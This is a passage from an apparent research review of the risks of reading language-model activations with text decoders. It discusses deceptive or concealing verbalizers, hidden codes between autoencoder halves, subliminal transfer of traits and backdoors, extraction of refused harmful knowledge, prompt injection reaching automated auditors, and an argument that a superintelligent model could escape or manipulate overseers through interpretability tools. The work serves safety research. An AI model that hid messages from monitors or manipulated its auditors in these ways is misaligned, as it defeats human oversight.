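Unlike a chatbot, a decoder usually receives one activation, or a few dozen, instead of the conversation. It has no tools, so it can't run code or send messages. It writes one description and stops, without learning how anyone responded, so a model can't gradually persuade someone by adjusting to their reactions.

Researchers can easily undo some of these limits. If they include an oracle's last answer in its next prompt and ask a follow-up question, the oracle is in a conversation again. If an automated auditor reads a decoder's descriptions and uses them to decide what to do next, the decoder can influence how the auditor uses its tools.

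The decoder can also recover some of what researchers have withheld from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the original passage word for word. Their prompt also describes the decoder as "a meticulous AI researcher conducting an important investigation" into activation vectors. A capable model could infer from this that somebody will read its description to learn about another model.

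The decoder's weights also keep factual knowledge, some of which might be dangerous, and may keep dispositions such as a tendency to conceal something. Fine-tuning could weaken a disposition, but the training data for these decoders does not target any particular one.

The decoder can also generate more text than the reply being examined. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers decoded the activations at 50 tokens per conversation to look for awareness of being tested. Each description can be up to 500 tokens long, so decoding one conversation could produce up to 25,000 tokens of new text.

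### How much information the output can carry

One way to compare the methods is to ask how many different outputs each could produce. If a method has $N$ possible outputs, one reading can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the limit is

$$C = n \log_2 V.$$

With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen2.5-7B's, each token can carry up to 17.2 bits. This gives the following limits:

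| Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Yes/no probe | 1 bit |
| Top 30 tokens from the logit lens, in order | About 516 bits |
| 500-token description of an activation | About 8,600 bits |
| 500-token reply in a conversation | About 8,600 bits |

The maximum amount of information a text can carry is the same for a description and a reply of the same length. A developer who forbids replies because they could carry too much information would not lower that maximum by allowing equally long descriptions instead.

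These are limits on capacity, and much less information actually gets through. Only a tiny share of possible 500-token sequences are readable English. The verbalizer's words also depend partly on random sampling, so some of the variation between descriptions carries no information about the activation. For the logit lens, the limit falls to about 409 bits if the reader ignores the order of the tokens.

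The amount of information that can be extracted also depends on the number of readings. A yes/no probe applied to all 60,000 activations from a 1,000-token document in a 60-layer model could output 60,000 bits, about seven times the limit for one description. The 50 descriptions in the Opus audit could together carry up to 430,000 bits.

However, capacity is a poor measure of danger. Sixty thousand answers to one question are unlikely to persuade anyone or explain how to make a weapon unless the reader knows a code for turning them into something else, while a single paragraph can do either without a code. Capacity is more useful for judging how much hidden information a model could pass to another system that knew how to decode it.

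More capacity doesn't necessarily make an output more useful to an auditor either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether a judge could pick out the true account of a conversation. The logit lens's top 30 tokens closed at most 7% of the gap to a perfect score. The autoencoders' much longer descriptions helped only somewhat more, closing 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma.

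### Whether a verbalizer has any reason to mislead

One argument for microscope AI is that the system doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. A cleaning robot must predict what its motor commands will do. A system that answers questions may also predict how its answers will affect people, and choose answers for that effect. With microscope AI, people build the interface separately and use it to examine what the model has already learned. If the model doesn't predict how readers will react, it cannot manipulate or deceive them.

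This argument works well for a linear probe but is weaker for a verbalizer, which uses a language model's ability to write. Any model trained on large amounts of human conversation has learned a lot about how people react to words, so the safety of a verbalizer depends on whether it uses this knowledge when it describes an activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because it has only one activation to work from and training rewards it for describing that activation completely. They compare their method with asking the studied model, after a conversation, whether it was being tested. A deceptive model could lie, and even an honest one could notice clues it had missed during the conversation and report a suspicion it did not have at the time.

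The reward depends only on the reconstruction, not on what a human reader believes. Omitting a fact that accounts for part of the activation should lower the reward, and a lie that doesn't help reconstruction wastes space.

An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports part of this argument. The researchers had Claude work a love of Carthage into each summary used for the warm start, so that it would be hard to separate from the useful content. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, two of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned it, and neither expressed any affection for it.

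Getting a small claim wrong lowers the reconstruction score much less than getting a recurring theme wrong. In Dingeto's tests, replacing a specific claim with a false alternative usually made little difference to the score. Dingeto also shows that a claim's effect on the reconstruction can differ from its effect on the studied model. If false claims about intentions also make little difference to the score, a verbalizer could change "plans to mislead the user" to "plans to help the user" and lose almost no reward.

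Training doesn't reward a verbalizer for misleading people, but it barely penalizes some false statements that would mislead them. The verbalizer began as a copy of the studied model that researchers had trained to write summaries, and in these cases its output depends more on that starting point. If the copy inherited a habit of concealment, the KL penalty meant to keep the English readable could also preserve that habit.

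The auditing game is encouraging because its verbalizer came from a model trained to conceal its motive, yet still revealed that motive. Mentions of the motive generally became more common during training, apart from a spike about halfway through that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, however, an oracle built on a model that hid a word rarely recovered the word. The difference may be due to the verbalizer's reconstruction reward, since oracles learn from questions and answers instead, or it may be due to the models or their secrets. Neither experiment shows what a much more capable model would do.

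A copy may also be unable to describe something its weights represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes unusual behavior. The model might be unable to say what the trigger is, even if other tools can detect it. A verbalizer built from that model could therefore omit the trigger without any deliberate concealment.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the studied model, so they might develop a code that people don't notice. For example, an unnecessary adjective in the second sentence of the verbalizer's text could stand for a hostile goal. The reconstructor would decode it and the reward would stay high, but a human reader would learn nothing about the goal.

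Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, all without changing their meaning. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to a few sentences lowered the score much more, but those changes also removed information.

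*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared the usual reconstructors with ones from a different autoencoder. On Qwen's descriptions, the outside reconstructor picked out the true account just as well as Qwen's own. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better when the account kept its original wording. This suggests that Gemma's autoencoder had developed some private conventions, though it is not evidence of concealment.

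Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also adds unsupported details. In the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, the share of false claims stayed roughly level, so the increase in unsupported details may depend on the model or the measure.

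Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess at the activation. Two descriptions that suggest different ranges of possible activations earn the same reward if their best guesses are equally good. When the reward took these ranges into account, descriptions for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models remained as useful, and unsupported details grew less. Even with this reward, the verbalizer still begins as a copy of the model under suspicion.

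### Translating the activation or telling a plausible story

A decoder can also mislead people without any tendency to deceive. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen, using the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal.

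To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter uses much of the predictor's computation, so this method is similar to self-decoding.

The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of reporter that could result:

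- A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into terms that people understand. It reports the theft even if the video looks normal.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer. It says that the diamond is safe.

The two reporters, the translator and the human simulator, give the same answers in easy cases but differ on cases that would fool a person. Training on easy cases therefore gives no reason to prefer the translator. If people have mislabelled some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better because it repeats their mistakes.

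LatentQA and Activation Oracles face much the same problem, because many of their training answers come from the text or instructions that produced the activation. A decoder could learn to translate the activation, or it could learn text inversion, which means recovering the text and saying what a well-informed reader would conclude from it.

The warm start for natural language autoencoders encourages this even more directly, because Claude writes the target summaries from the text alone. A verbalizer that predicted Claude's guesses exactly would do perfectly at this stage, even if those guesses were wrong about what the studied model was computing.

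The later reinforcement learning uses a reward that depends on the activation, and it doesn't use these summaries as targets. This might seem to favor direct translation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related proposal for solving the reporter problem, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

A reporter could pass this test without translating the predictor's state. It could use the state as a random seed to choose among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would vary with the state, as the reward requires, but they would not explain it. When simulating a person is much easier than translating, this strategy could also be easier than translating.

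Reconstruction is a stricter test because a description must contain enough information to rebuild the activation. But an autoencoder can pass it with made-up descriptions chosen by a consistent rule. The autoencoder that started from false summaries came close to doing this.

Decoders sometimes output information that a reader of the text could not have known, such as the secret words in the Taboo experiments. Researchers could confirm those answers because they had chosen the words.

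Experimenters have no such check for most claims about what a model plans or intends. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that they can label such a claim true or false only if they have solved the reporter problem or assumed it away. Its main tests avoid the problem by using claims that anyone can check against the conversation, and its hint experiment avoids it by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint.

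Researchers would struggle to tell a human simulator from a deceptive verbalizer by reading their descriptions. If a dangerous model's harmful plan looked harmless to anyone reading the model's text, both could describe the plan as harmless.

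## What harm decoded text could do

An auditor who believes a false description of an activation may clear a dangerous model. Whether or not it is accurate, decoded text could also contain dangerous knowledge, manipulate the person or program that reads it, or carry a hidden signal into another model. Researchers have run experiments on dangerous knowledge and hidden signals, though seldom with decoded text itself. The evidence for manipulation is almost entirely theoretical.

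### Dangerous knowledge

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or hacking. This training changes what a model writes, but much of the knowledge stays in the weights. Pan and colleagues used LatentQA to find out how much of that knowledge someone could still extract from a safety-trained model.

They used the decoder to steer the model, as in their other experiments, and then gave the altered model 30 harmful and 30 benign prompts. It gave harmful responses to all the harmful prompts and to 87% of the benign ones. Prompting alone produced no harmful responses.

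The figure for benign prompts suggests that the edit gave the model a general tendency to produce harmful text. If the edit had only removed refusals, the model would still give innocent answers to innocent questions.

The altered model, not the decoder, wrote all of these responses. In a study of internals alone, nobody would have sampled from the altered model, so the harmful text would never have existed. The decoder supplied only a gradient, and anyone who has a model's weights can also weaken its refusals by ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment matters for decoded text because the knowledge needed to write the responses had survived safety training, and a decoder built from the same model starts with that knowledge.

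Pan and colleagues did not test whether the decoder itself would refuse to write something harmful. It might not, because a chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests, and a decoder's prompt usually contains only a request to describe a vector.

Two earlier results suggest that decoding can reveal information a model would withhold. In the SelfIE experiments, LLaMA refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, while many of its activations decoded to the materials for one. An oracle built from Qwen disclosed facts about politically sensitive subjects that Qwen tends to conceal. It sometimes did so without receiving any activation, so the extra training may have made the model more willing to disclose them. But such training may not weaken a model's refusal to help with weapons as easily.

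Researchers could directly test whether decoded text reveals harmful information by decoding activations from harmful requests that the studied model refuses and counting how often the text contains usable detail. They could then run the decoder with no activation to see how much it supplies by itself. If a model is dangerous because of what it knows, they would want to run this test on a weaker related model first.

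The danger also depends on the type of decoder. If the harmful information was in the passage researchers gave the studied model, decoding tells them nothing new. If it comes from the model's weights, a natural language autoencoder is still a poor way to extract it. Instructions for making something dangerous depend on exact quantities and steps, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that specific claims were the least reliable part of their verbalizer's output. Readers also can't ask the verbalizer questions or have it continue.

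An oracle takes questions, so someone could inject an arbitrary activation, ask about a weapon and receive an answer that does not depend on the activation. If the oracle's training had weakened its refusals, this person would in effect be using the dangerous model as a chatbot with fewer safeguards than the original.

### An attack on the reader

In 2022, before any of these decoders existed, Thane Ruthenis argued in the forum post *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* that a superintelligent model could escape through the tools people use to examine it. In this scenario, the model thinks in a pattern that turns into malicious software when the tool reads it, much as people can already make DNA that infects the computer used to sequence it. Discussions of how interpretability might fail had usually concerned models that hide their plans.

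The argument has three steps. A tool able to interpret such a mind would be too complicated for anyone to verify fully. It would therefore contain flaws, and a sufficiently intelligent model would find and exploit them. What happens next depends on how people use the tool:

- If people study the output, the malicious software takes over the machine that runs the tool. If that machine has no network connection, the model might first have to manipulate a person.
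- If the readings feed back into training automatically, the tool can change the model's weights. A model that controls the tool can then rewrite itself.

Ruthenis concluded that developers must align a model before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they could not safely examine it at all.

SelfIE has already used the automatic arrangement in its Reinforcement Control method, where LLaMA's descriptions of its own activations determined how its weights changed. LLaMA was far too weak to exploit this, but a much more capable model in the same position would have some influence over its own training.

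**Replies to the argument.** One commenter objected that the argument applies only to a superintelligence, not to the alarmingly capable successors of current systems. Ruthenis agreed, but said developers could fail to notice when a system becomes superintelligent, especially if its abilities grew suddenly. Another commenter thought that much less intelligent systems would already threaten human survival, and that people should worry about those first.

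In a different reply, a commenter argued that engineers can build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security holes, because the interface is far simpler than the AI or its training environment. They would have to avoid programming languages such as C that permit memory errors, and do without some large pieces of existing software. The commenter accepted that the model might still trick people into breaking the security themselves.

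If a system automatically cuts the power whenever it detects a particular plan, nobody has to read its output, so the model has nobody to persuade. Ruthenis conceded that this would be fairly secure, but expected a superintelligence to make sure that the detector never went off. That would leave the developers with a useless alarm, although it is a less serious failure than an escape through the tool. Researchers can also train a model to evade tools that read its activations, so a silent detector would not prove that a model is harmless.

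The commenters also discussed homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Developers could encrypt the whole training process and decrypt only the interpretability results, on an isolated computer. One commenter doubted that the technique would become practical in time. Ruthenis thought that even then the model could influence people through the results. They would rely on the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model, so it would produce results that led them to approve. This version of the attack needs no software flaw and is the most relevant to decoders that write sentences.

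As software, a decoder is close to the narrow interface that the commenter recommended, because it receives a fixed-length vector, performs a fixed kind of arithmetic and returns tokens. The weak point is how the text is used afterwards.

A model under study could try to control the decoded text by shaping its own activations, but this looks very hard. It would have to produce a vector that makes another network write a chosen message. If it only reads passages that researchers supply, it also never sees what the decoder wrote. In self-decoding, a copy of the model writes the description. That copy faces neither obstacle because it chooses the words itself, although its training doesn't reward it for influencing anyone.

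The reader may also be another AI system, such as the automated auditor in the auditing game. Such agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions in text it was supposed to analyse. This requires no superintelligence and could happen by accident. Verbalizers sometimes quote the studied model's input word for word, so an instruction planted in a document could pass through the activation and the description to the agent. No experiment on these decoders has tested that route, but researchers have seen each step separately.

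None of the studies of Patchscopes, SelfIE, LatentQA, Activation Oracles or natural language autoencoders reports a decoder that addressed its reader or tried to manipulate them. This is weak reassurance, because those studies were designed to test other things and mostly used small models. In the closest test, reinforcement learning almost entirely removed the planted love of Carthage. But a fixed slogan is the easiest kind of influence to remove. A message that appeared only in a few important cases would lower the reconstruction score much less.

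### Weighing what a reading reveals against its risk

If rich readings carry some risk, researchers need a way to decide which ones are worth the risk. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, also from 2022, compares interpretability with biosecurity research. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without requiring anyone to create a new pathogen, while research that makes a virus more dangerous to study it may help attackers more than defenders. The post argues that interpretability is usually like the vaccine because it needs no new AI capability, works on both small and large models, and can be used during training. Researchers may also be able to run only part of a network, which avoids the risk of running all of it.

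A commenter replied that the answer differs from tool to tool. On this view, people should treat an interpretability tool as an information channel and ask how much they learn for each bit that passes through it. Against that benefit they should set the risk that the model uses the channel to hack or manipulate them. The commenter expected a tool to do more harm than good under three conditions:

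1. People learn little from each bit.
2. The model is very capable, or the tool helps companies to make it more so.
3. The computer security around the model is weak.

The same comment warned against publishing tools online, because a model trained on the whole internet would have learned how a published tool works and what its users expect to see, and could use both to mislead those users. This applies to every decoder covered here, since all are public.

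Another reader noticed that the post was about the danger that interpretability research might speed up AI development, while the comment was about the danger that an AI might take control of the people who study it. A tool could pose one of these dangers without the other.

By the commenter's measure, free text is an inefficient way to learn about a model. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions helped a judge only somewhat more than the logit lens's top 30 tokens did, although a full-length description can carry about 17 times as many bits. But the test was multiple-choice, so someone had already written down the possible answers. Descriptions can also suggest a problem nobody had thought of, as they did with the mistranslated training data for Claude Opus 4.6, and counting bits doesn't measure how valuable that is.

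The second and third conditions suggest that the same decoder could be a reasonable risk with one model but not with another. A 7-billion-parameter model that hides the word "moon" can do little harm through 500 tokens of decoded text. For a model that people fear mainly because it is persuasive, every decoded paragraph would need a stronger justification.

### Hidden codes between the two halves of an autoencoder

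A description could also hide a message that its human reader doesn't notice, which is called steganography. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this between the verbalizer and the reconstructor when they paraphrased, shuffled and translated the descriptions, though they expect that enough optimization would eventually produce it.

The tests can detect a code that depends on wording, word order or language, but they would miss one that depends on which claims the verbalizer makes. For example, if a verbalizer always described Latin American textiles as Portuguese, a faithful paraphrase or translation would keep the substitution.

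A code used only for one rare fact would also be hard to find because the tests average a score over many activations, and one small fact has very little effect on that average. A verbalizer could signal a hostile goal in one description out of a thousand without noticeably changing the result.

Denamganaï's comparison with reconstructors from a different autoencoder tests for private conventions more directly. The table shows how far each verbalizer's own reconstructor led the outsider at picking out the true account of a conversation, in percentage points of the gap to a perfect score:

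| Descriptions written for | True account in its original wording | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | −5.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +12.2 | −18.0 |

The differences for Qwen are small enough to be chance. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outsider with the original wording, which is the evidence for private conventions, but it did significantly worse with the paraphrased account.

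Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The design may have contributed to it, because only the true account was reworded. A private code for a description's meaning should still have helped after the rewording, so the convention in Gemma's autoencoder probably concerns phrasing more than facts. Conventions also don't explain why the descriptions were so poor at separating true accounts from false ones, since both autoencoders had that problem.

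Denamganaï also found that a reconstructor could rebuild activations from an outsider's plain English almost as well as from its partner's descriptions. The released autoencoders therefore rely mainly on ordinary language. But they come from fairly short training runs on small models, and no one yet knows what much longer training, or a model with a reason to hide something, would do.

### Subliminal learning

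Text can carry a hidden signal even when no other model has been trained to read it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mention cats, but when the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on them, it sometimes starts to name the cat as its favourite animal, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

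In the original experiments, the effect largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A short calculation shows why this would help. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input $x$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J(x)\,\delta$, where the matrix $J(x)$ records how the outputs respond to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one step of size η changes the student's weights by

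$$\Delta = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\,\delta.$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is then

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\,\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

This overlap can never be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever $x$ is about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs depend on those weights differently, and the overlap can have either sign. The calculation holds only for small changes and doesn't predict how strongly any particular trait will appear.

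Researchers disagree about how the signal reaches the student. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that the transfer depends on a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Hiding those tokens from the student removes most of the effect.

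The signal can be as simple as a slight preference for some numbers over others, which nobody reading the lists would notice. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher used each number at the start of its lists. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, so that no number depended on its neighbours or on the prompt. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters.

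Tang and colleagues also tested which similarities between the models matter. They varied the random weights from which the models' original training started and the order of the training data. For each pair of models, they trained many students and counted those that gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any student in a comparison group, which was trained on number lists that had no bias.

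| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student don't have to start from the same model, but the effect is much stronger when they do. Larger models follow the same pattern. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data: a million number lists written by a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B. A student built from the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers.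 A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which answers the claim that it is an artefact of LoRA.

Decoded text consists of sentences, so the most relevant experiment is one that used sentences rather than numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase existing text while keeping the meaning. Student models trained on the paraphrases chose that animal up to 19 percentage points more often. This happened when the text was unrelated to the animal and even when it expressed dislike of it, so checking what the text said could not have revealed the problem.

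Traits also seem to pass between model families more easily through natural language than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which a trait passed between families through ordinary text. Text has more ways to hint at a trait through its meaning, so this transfer may work differently from transfer that depends on shared weights.

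A liking for cats is harmless, and most of these experiments can't show that the student acquired one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the student may only have become more likely to mention the animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested more complicated traits. Unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters to 59.8%. The best steering vector the researchers found raised it only from 27.3% to 48.8%, so the student apparently learned more than a single vector can supply. The paper also reports that a backdoor transferred. The students always remained less capable than their teachers.

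### Decoded text as training data

None of these experiments trained a student on decoded activations, so the connection to decoders is an inference. In self-decoding, a model with nearly the same weights as the studied model writes the descriptions. They resemble the paraphrases in Gisler and colleagues' experiment because the model chooses the words, but something else determines most of the content.

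A developer might later train another model on a collection of these descriptions. A verbalizer takes a lot of compute to run, so the developer might train a smaller model to imitate it. They might also use past audits to train a better automated auditor. If the developer publishes the descriptions, they could end up in the web text that future models learn from. If a model trained on the descriptions belongs to the same family as the dangerous one, it might acquire some of the dangerous model's traits from text that looked entirely harmless.

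The risk would be greatest for students most closely related to the dangerous model. In Tang and colleagues' results, the effect was by far the strongest between copies of one model. A developer who decides that one version of a model is too dangerous will probably try to build a safer version from the same pretrained model. A student from another company's model family would probably be safer, though perhaps not completely safe, because traits have passed between families in natural language.

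There would be enough text. Bazzani and Mossing's training runs each produced just over a million descriptions, about as many as the lists of numbers that made Qwen prefer cats.

It is much less certain that the descriptions would carry a dangerous trait at all. In the animal experiments, the trait influenced the teachers as they wrote. A decoder has had further training, and a disposition such as deceiving users might not affect the words it uses to describe a vector. But the backdoor result suggests that even a trait that appears only in special circumstances can pass to a student. Researchers could test this with existing secret-keeping models by training a fresh copy of the original model on a verbalizer's descriptions of neutral text and checking whether the copy has learned the secret. The verbalizer would have to be built from the secret-keeping model, because one built from the original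 model has no secret in its weights to pass on.

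## Ways to read activations with less generated text

A verbalizer built from the original version of a model has not learned anything the model picked up later in fine-tuning. An earlier version is therefore an obvious choice of decoder for a dangerous model, if it can still read the newer model's activations. Researchers have also tried decoders from unrelated models, and methods that output scores or short lists instead of free text.

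### A decoder built from an earlier version

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, took the four autoencoders that Anthropic's researchers had released and used them, unchanged, on fine-tuned versions of the same models. They first checked whether reconstruction got worse. For 20 versions of each model, each trained to hide a different word, the average change in the fraction of variance explained was:

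| Studied model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The score of Llama's autoencoder dropped a lot, but it had started higher, so it still ended up near the original Qwen's score. The Qwen autoencoder failed completely on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A decoder therefore seems to keep working after light fine-tuning but not after a long further training run, and a dangerous model may have had such a run since its last trusted version.

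Probes go out of date in the same way, but they can be repaired with little compute. Dingeto found that probes fitted to a small model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same text, then fitting a matrix and an offset to map between their activations, restored the probes in all nine cases. The same repair might work for a verbalizer, but Dingeto tried it only on probes.

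Blasi Núñez and colleagues then gave the verbalizers the difference between the two versions' activations for the same prompt $x$ and position $p$:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{ft}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ are the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. The verbalizers had been trained only on whole activations, so the researchers tested whether they could also describe sums and differences of activations. When the researchers combined activations in the pattern "king minus man plus woman", the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time.

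With neutral prompts, the descriptions of these differences revealed the hidden word for most of the fine-tuned models. They worked best at positions before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations there don't depend on what the user asks, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which question will reveal the word. The fine-tuned model also doesn't have to generate any tokens. Two of the words, "book" and "song", appeared in the descriptions of almost every model, so finding either one is weak evidence that it is the hidden word.

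A general tendency was harder to identify than a word. The researchers had an AI agent work out what fine-tuning on harmful advice had done to three Qwen models, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with the verbalizer's descriptions, 3.18 with an Activation Oracle's answers, and 3.55 with an older method that combines Patchscopes, the logit lens and steering. It averaged 1.80 when it could only ask the models a few questions. The verbalizer's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, and the agent mistook this repeated opening for the main finding.

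An earlier version also lacks some of what the studied model knows, and decoders tend to fill such gaps from their own knowledge. In Li and colleagues' experiments with invented people, decoders missed facts that only the studied model had learned and stated facts that only the decoders had learned. A negative result from an earlier version is therefore weak evidence. But a correct answer is stronger evidence than it would be in self-decoding, because the decoder could only have learned the secret from the activations.

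### A decoder from another model family

A decoder from another developer's model would generate the text without using the studied model's weights, but early results were poor. Besides their cross-family Patchscopes test, Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on LatentQA's questions using Llama's activations. It answered 0% to 20% of questions correctly on six kinds of fact, compared with 41% to 84% for a Llama decoder with the same training.

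*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gets much better results by putting a translator between the two models. This adapter is a small network that turns one activation into a series of vectors, which the decoder processes as if they were tokens. Training has two stages:

1. The decoder stays fixed while the adapter learns to produce vectors from which the decoder can reconstruct the text that the studied model had read up to that point.
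2. The adapter and a LoRA adapter on the decoder learn together to answer about 950,000 questions about such texts.

The studied model only has to read existing text, so researchers can save its activations in advance and then remove it from the machine. In one comparison, training a 4-billion-parameter decoder this way took less than half the GPU time of training a 12-billion-parameter model to decode its own activations.

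The table shows results for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The score, ROUGE-L, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer.

| Decoder | All tasks | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with an adapter | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-4B with an adapter | 0.274 | 0.265 |
| Llama, LatentQA | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| Llama, Activation Oracle | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Llama, Patchscopes | 0.071 | 0.017 |

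The Qwen decoder, half the size of Llama, did about as well as an oracle built from Llama itself. It also scored 0.299 on activations from Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. Scores on Llama's activations rose with decoder size, from 0.239 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.296 with 14 billion.

These scores provide little evidence about hidden knowledge or goals, because the first training stage is text inversion and the test questions are about passages of at most 64 tokens that the studied model had just read. The results show that an unrelated model can recover what another model was reading. An auditor would want to repeat the hidden-word experiments with such a decoder before relying on it for anything else.

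Each new model and layer also needs its own adapter, but researchers can reuse the decoder's question-answering training. A decoder trained on Qwen's activations, with only a new adapter for Llama's, scored 0.257 overall.

### Scoring a list of possible answers

Scoring a fixed list of answers, which worked well as a measure of an oracle's confidence, also avoids free text. Given the activation $h$ and the question $q$, each answer $a$ on the list $L$ receives the score

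$$s(a) = \frac{P(a \mid h, q)}{\sum_{a' \in L} P(a' \mid h, q)}$$

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared this method with free text on models that hide one of 20 words, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Activation Oracle | Free text | Scored list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
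| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. In a third to a half of those cases, scoring the list gave the right word. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of the scored answers, at least nine in ten were correct. On this task, scoring the list was more accurate than generating text. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no such list, and they consider this the hardest and most important case.

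Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, describe a way to score phrases without training a decoder. Their method, Concept Lens, builds on the Jacobian lens, which can show only single tokens. Suppose a model reads a sentence asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it probably has to think of a black hole first. The method looks for that unstated step as follows:

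1. **Find a first token.** The Jacobian lens ranks the vocabulary for the activation under study. In this example, "black" comes eighth.
2. **Propose phrases.** The studied model receives the original sentence and the token "black", and completes it in several ways, such as "black hole".
3. **Make a vector for each phrase.** The model reads a fixed prompt that tells it to remember the phrase $C$, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The researchers take the activations $h_t(C)$ over that last sentence, subtract the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position and compute a weighted average:
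$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t \left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right)$$
4. **Compare.** They convert $v_C$ to the layer under study, pass it and the original activation through the lens, and measure how closely the two results point in the same direction. The phrases then compete with ordinary tokens for a place in the ranking.

Only the second step generates text, a few tokens at a time, but that text comes from the studied model. The ranking doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose a phrase, so a person or an unrelated model could write the list of phrases instead.

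Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 prompts like the one about black holes, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a prompt as a success if the right phrase ranked in the top ten at any layer within a middle range.

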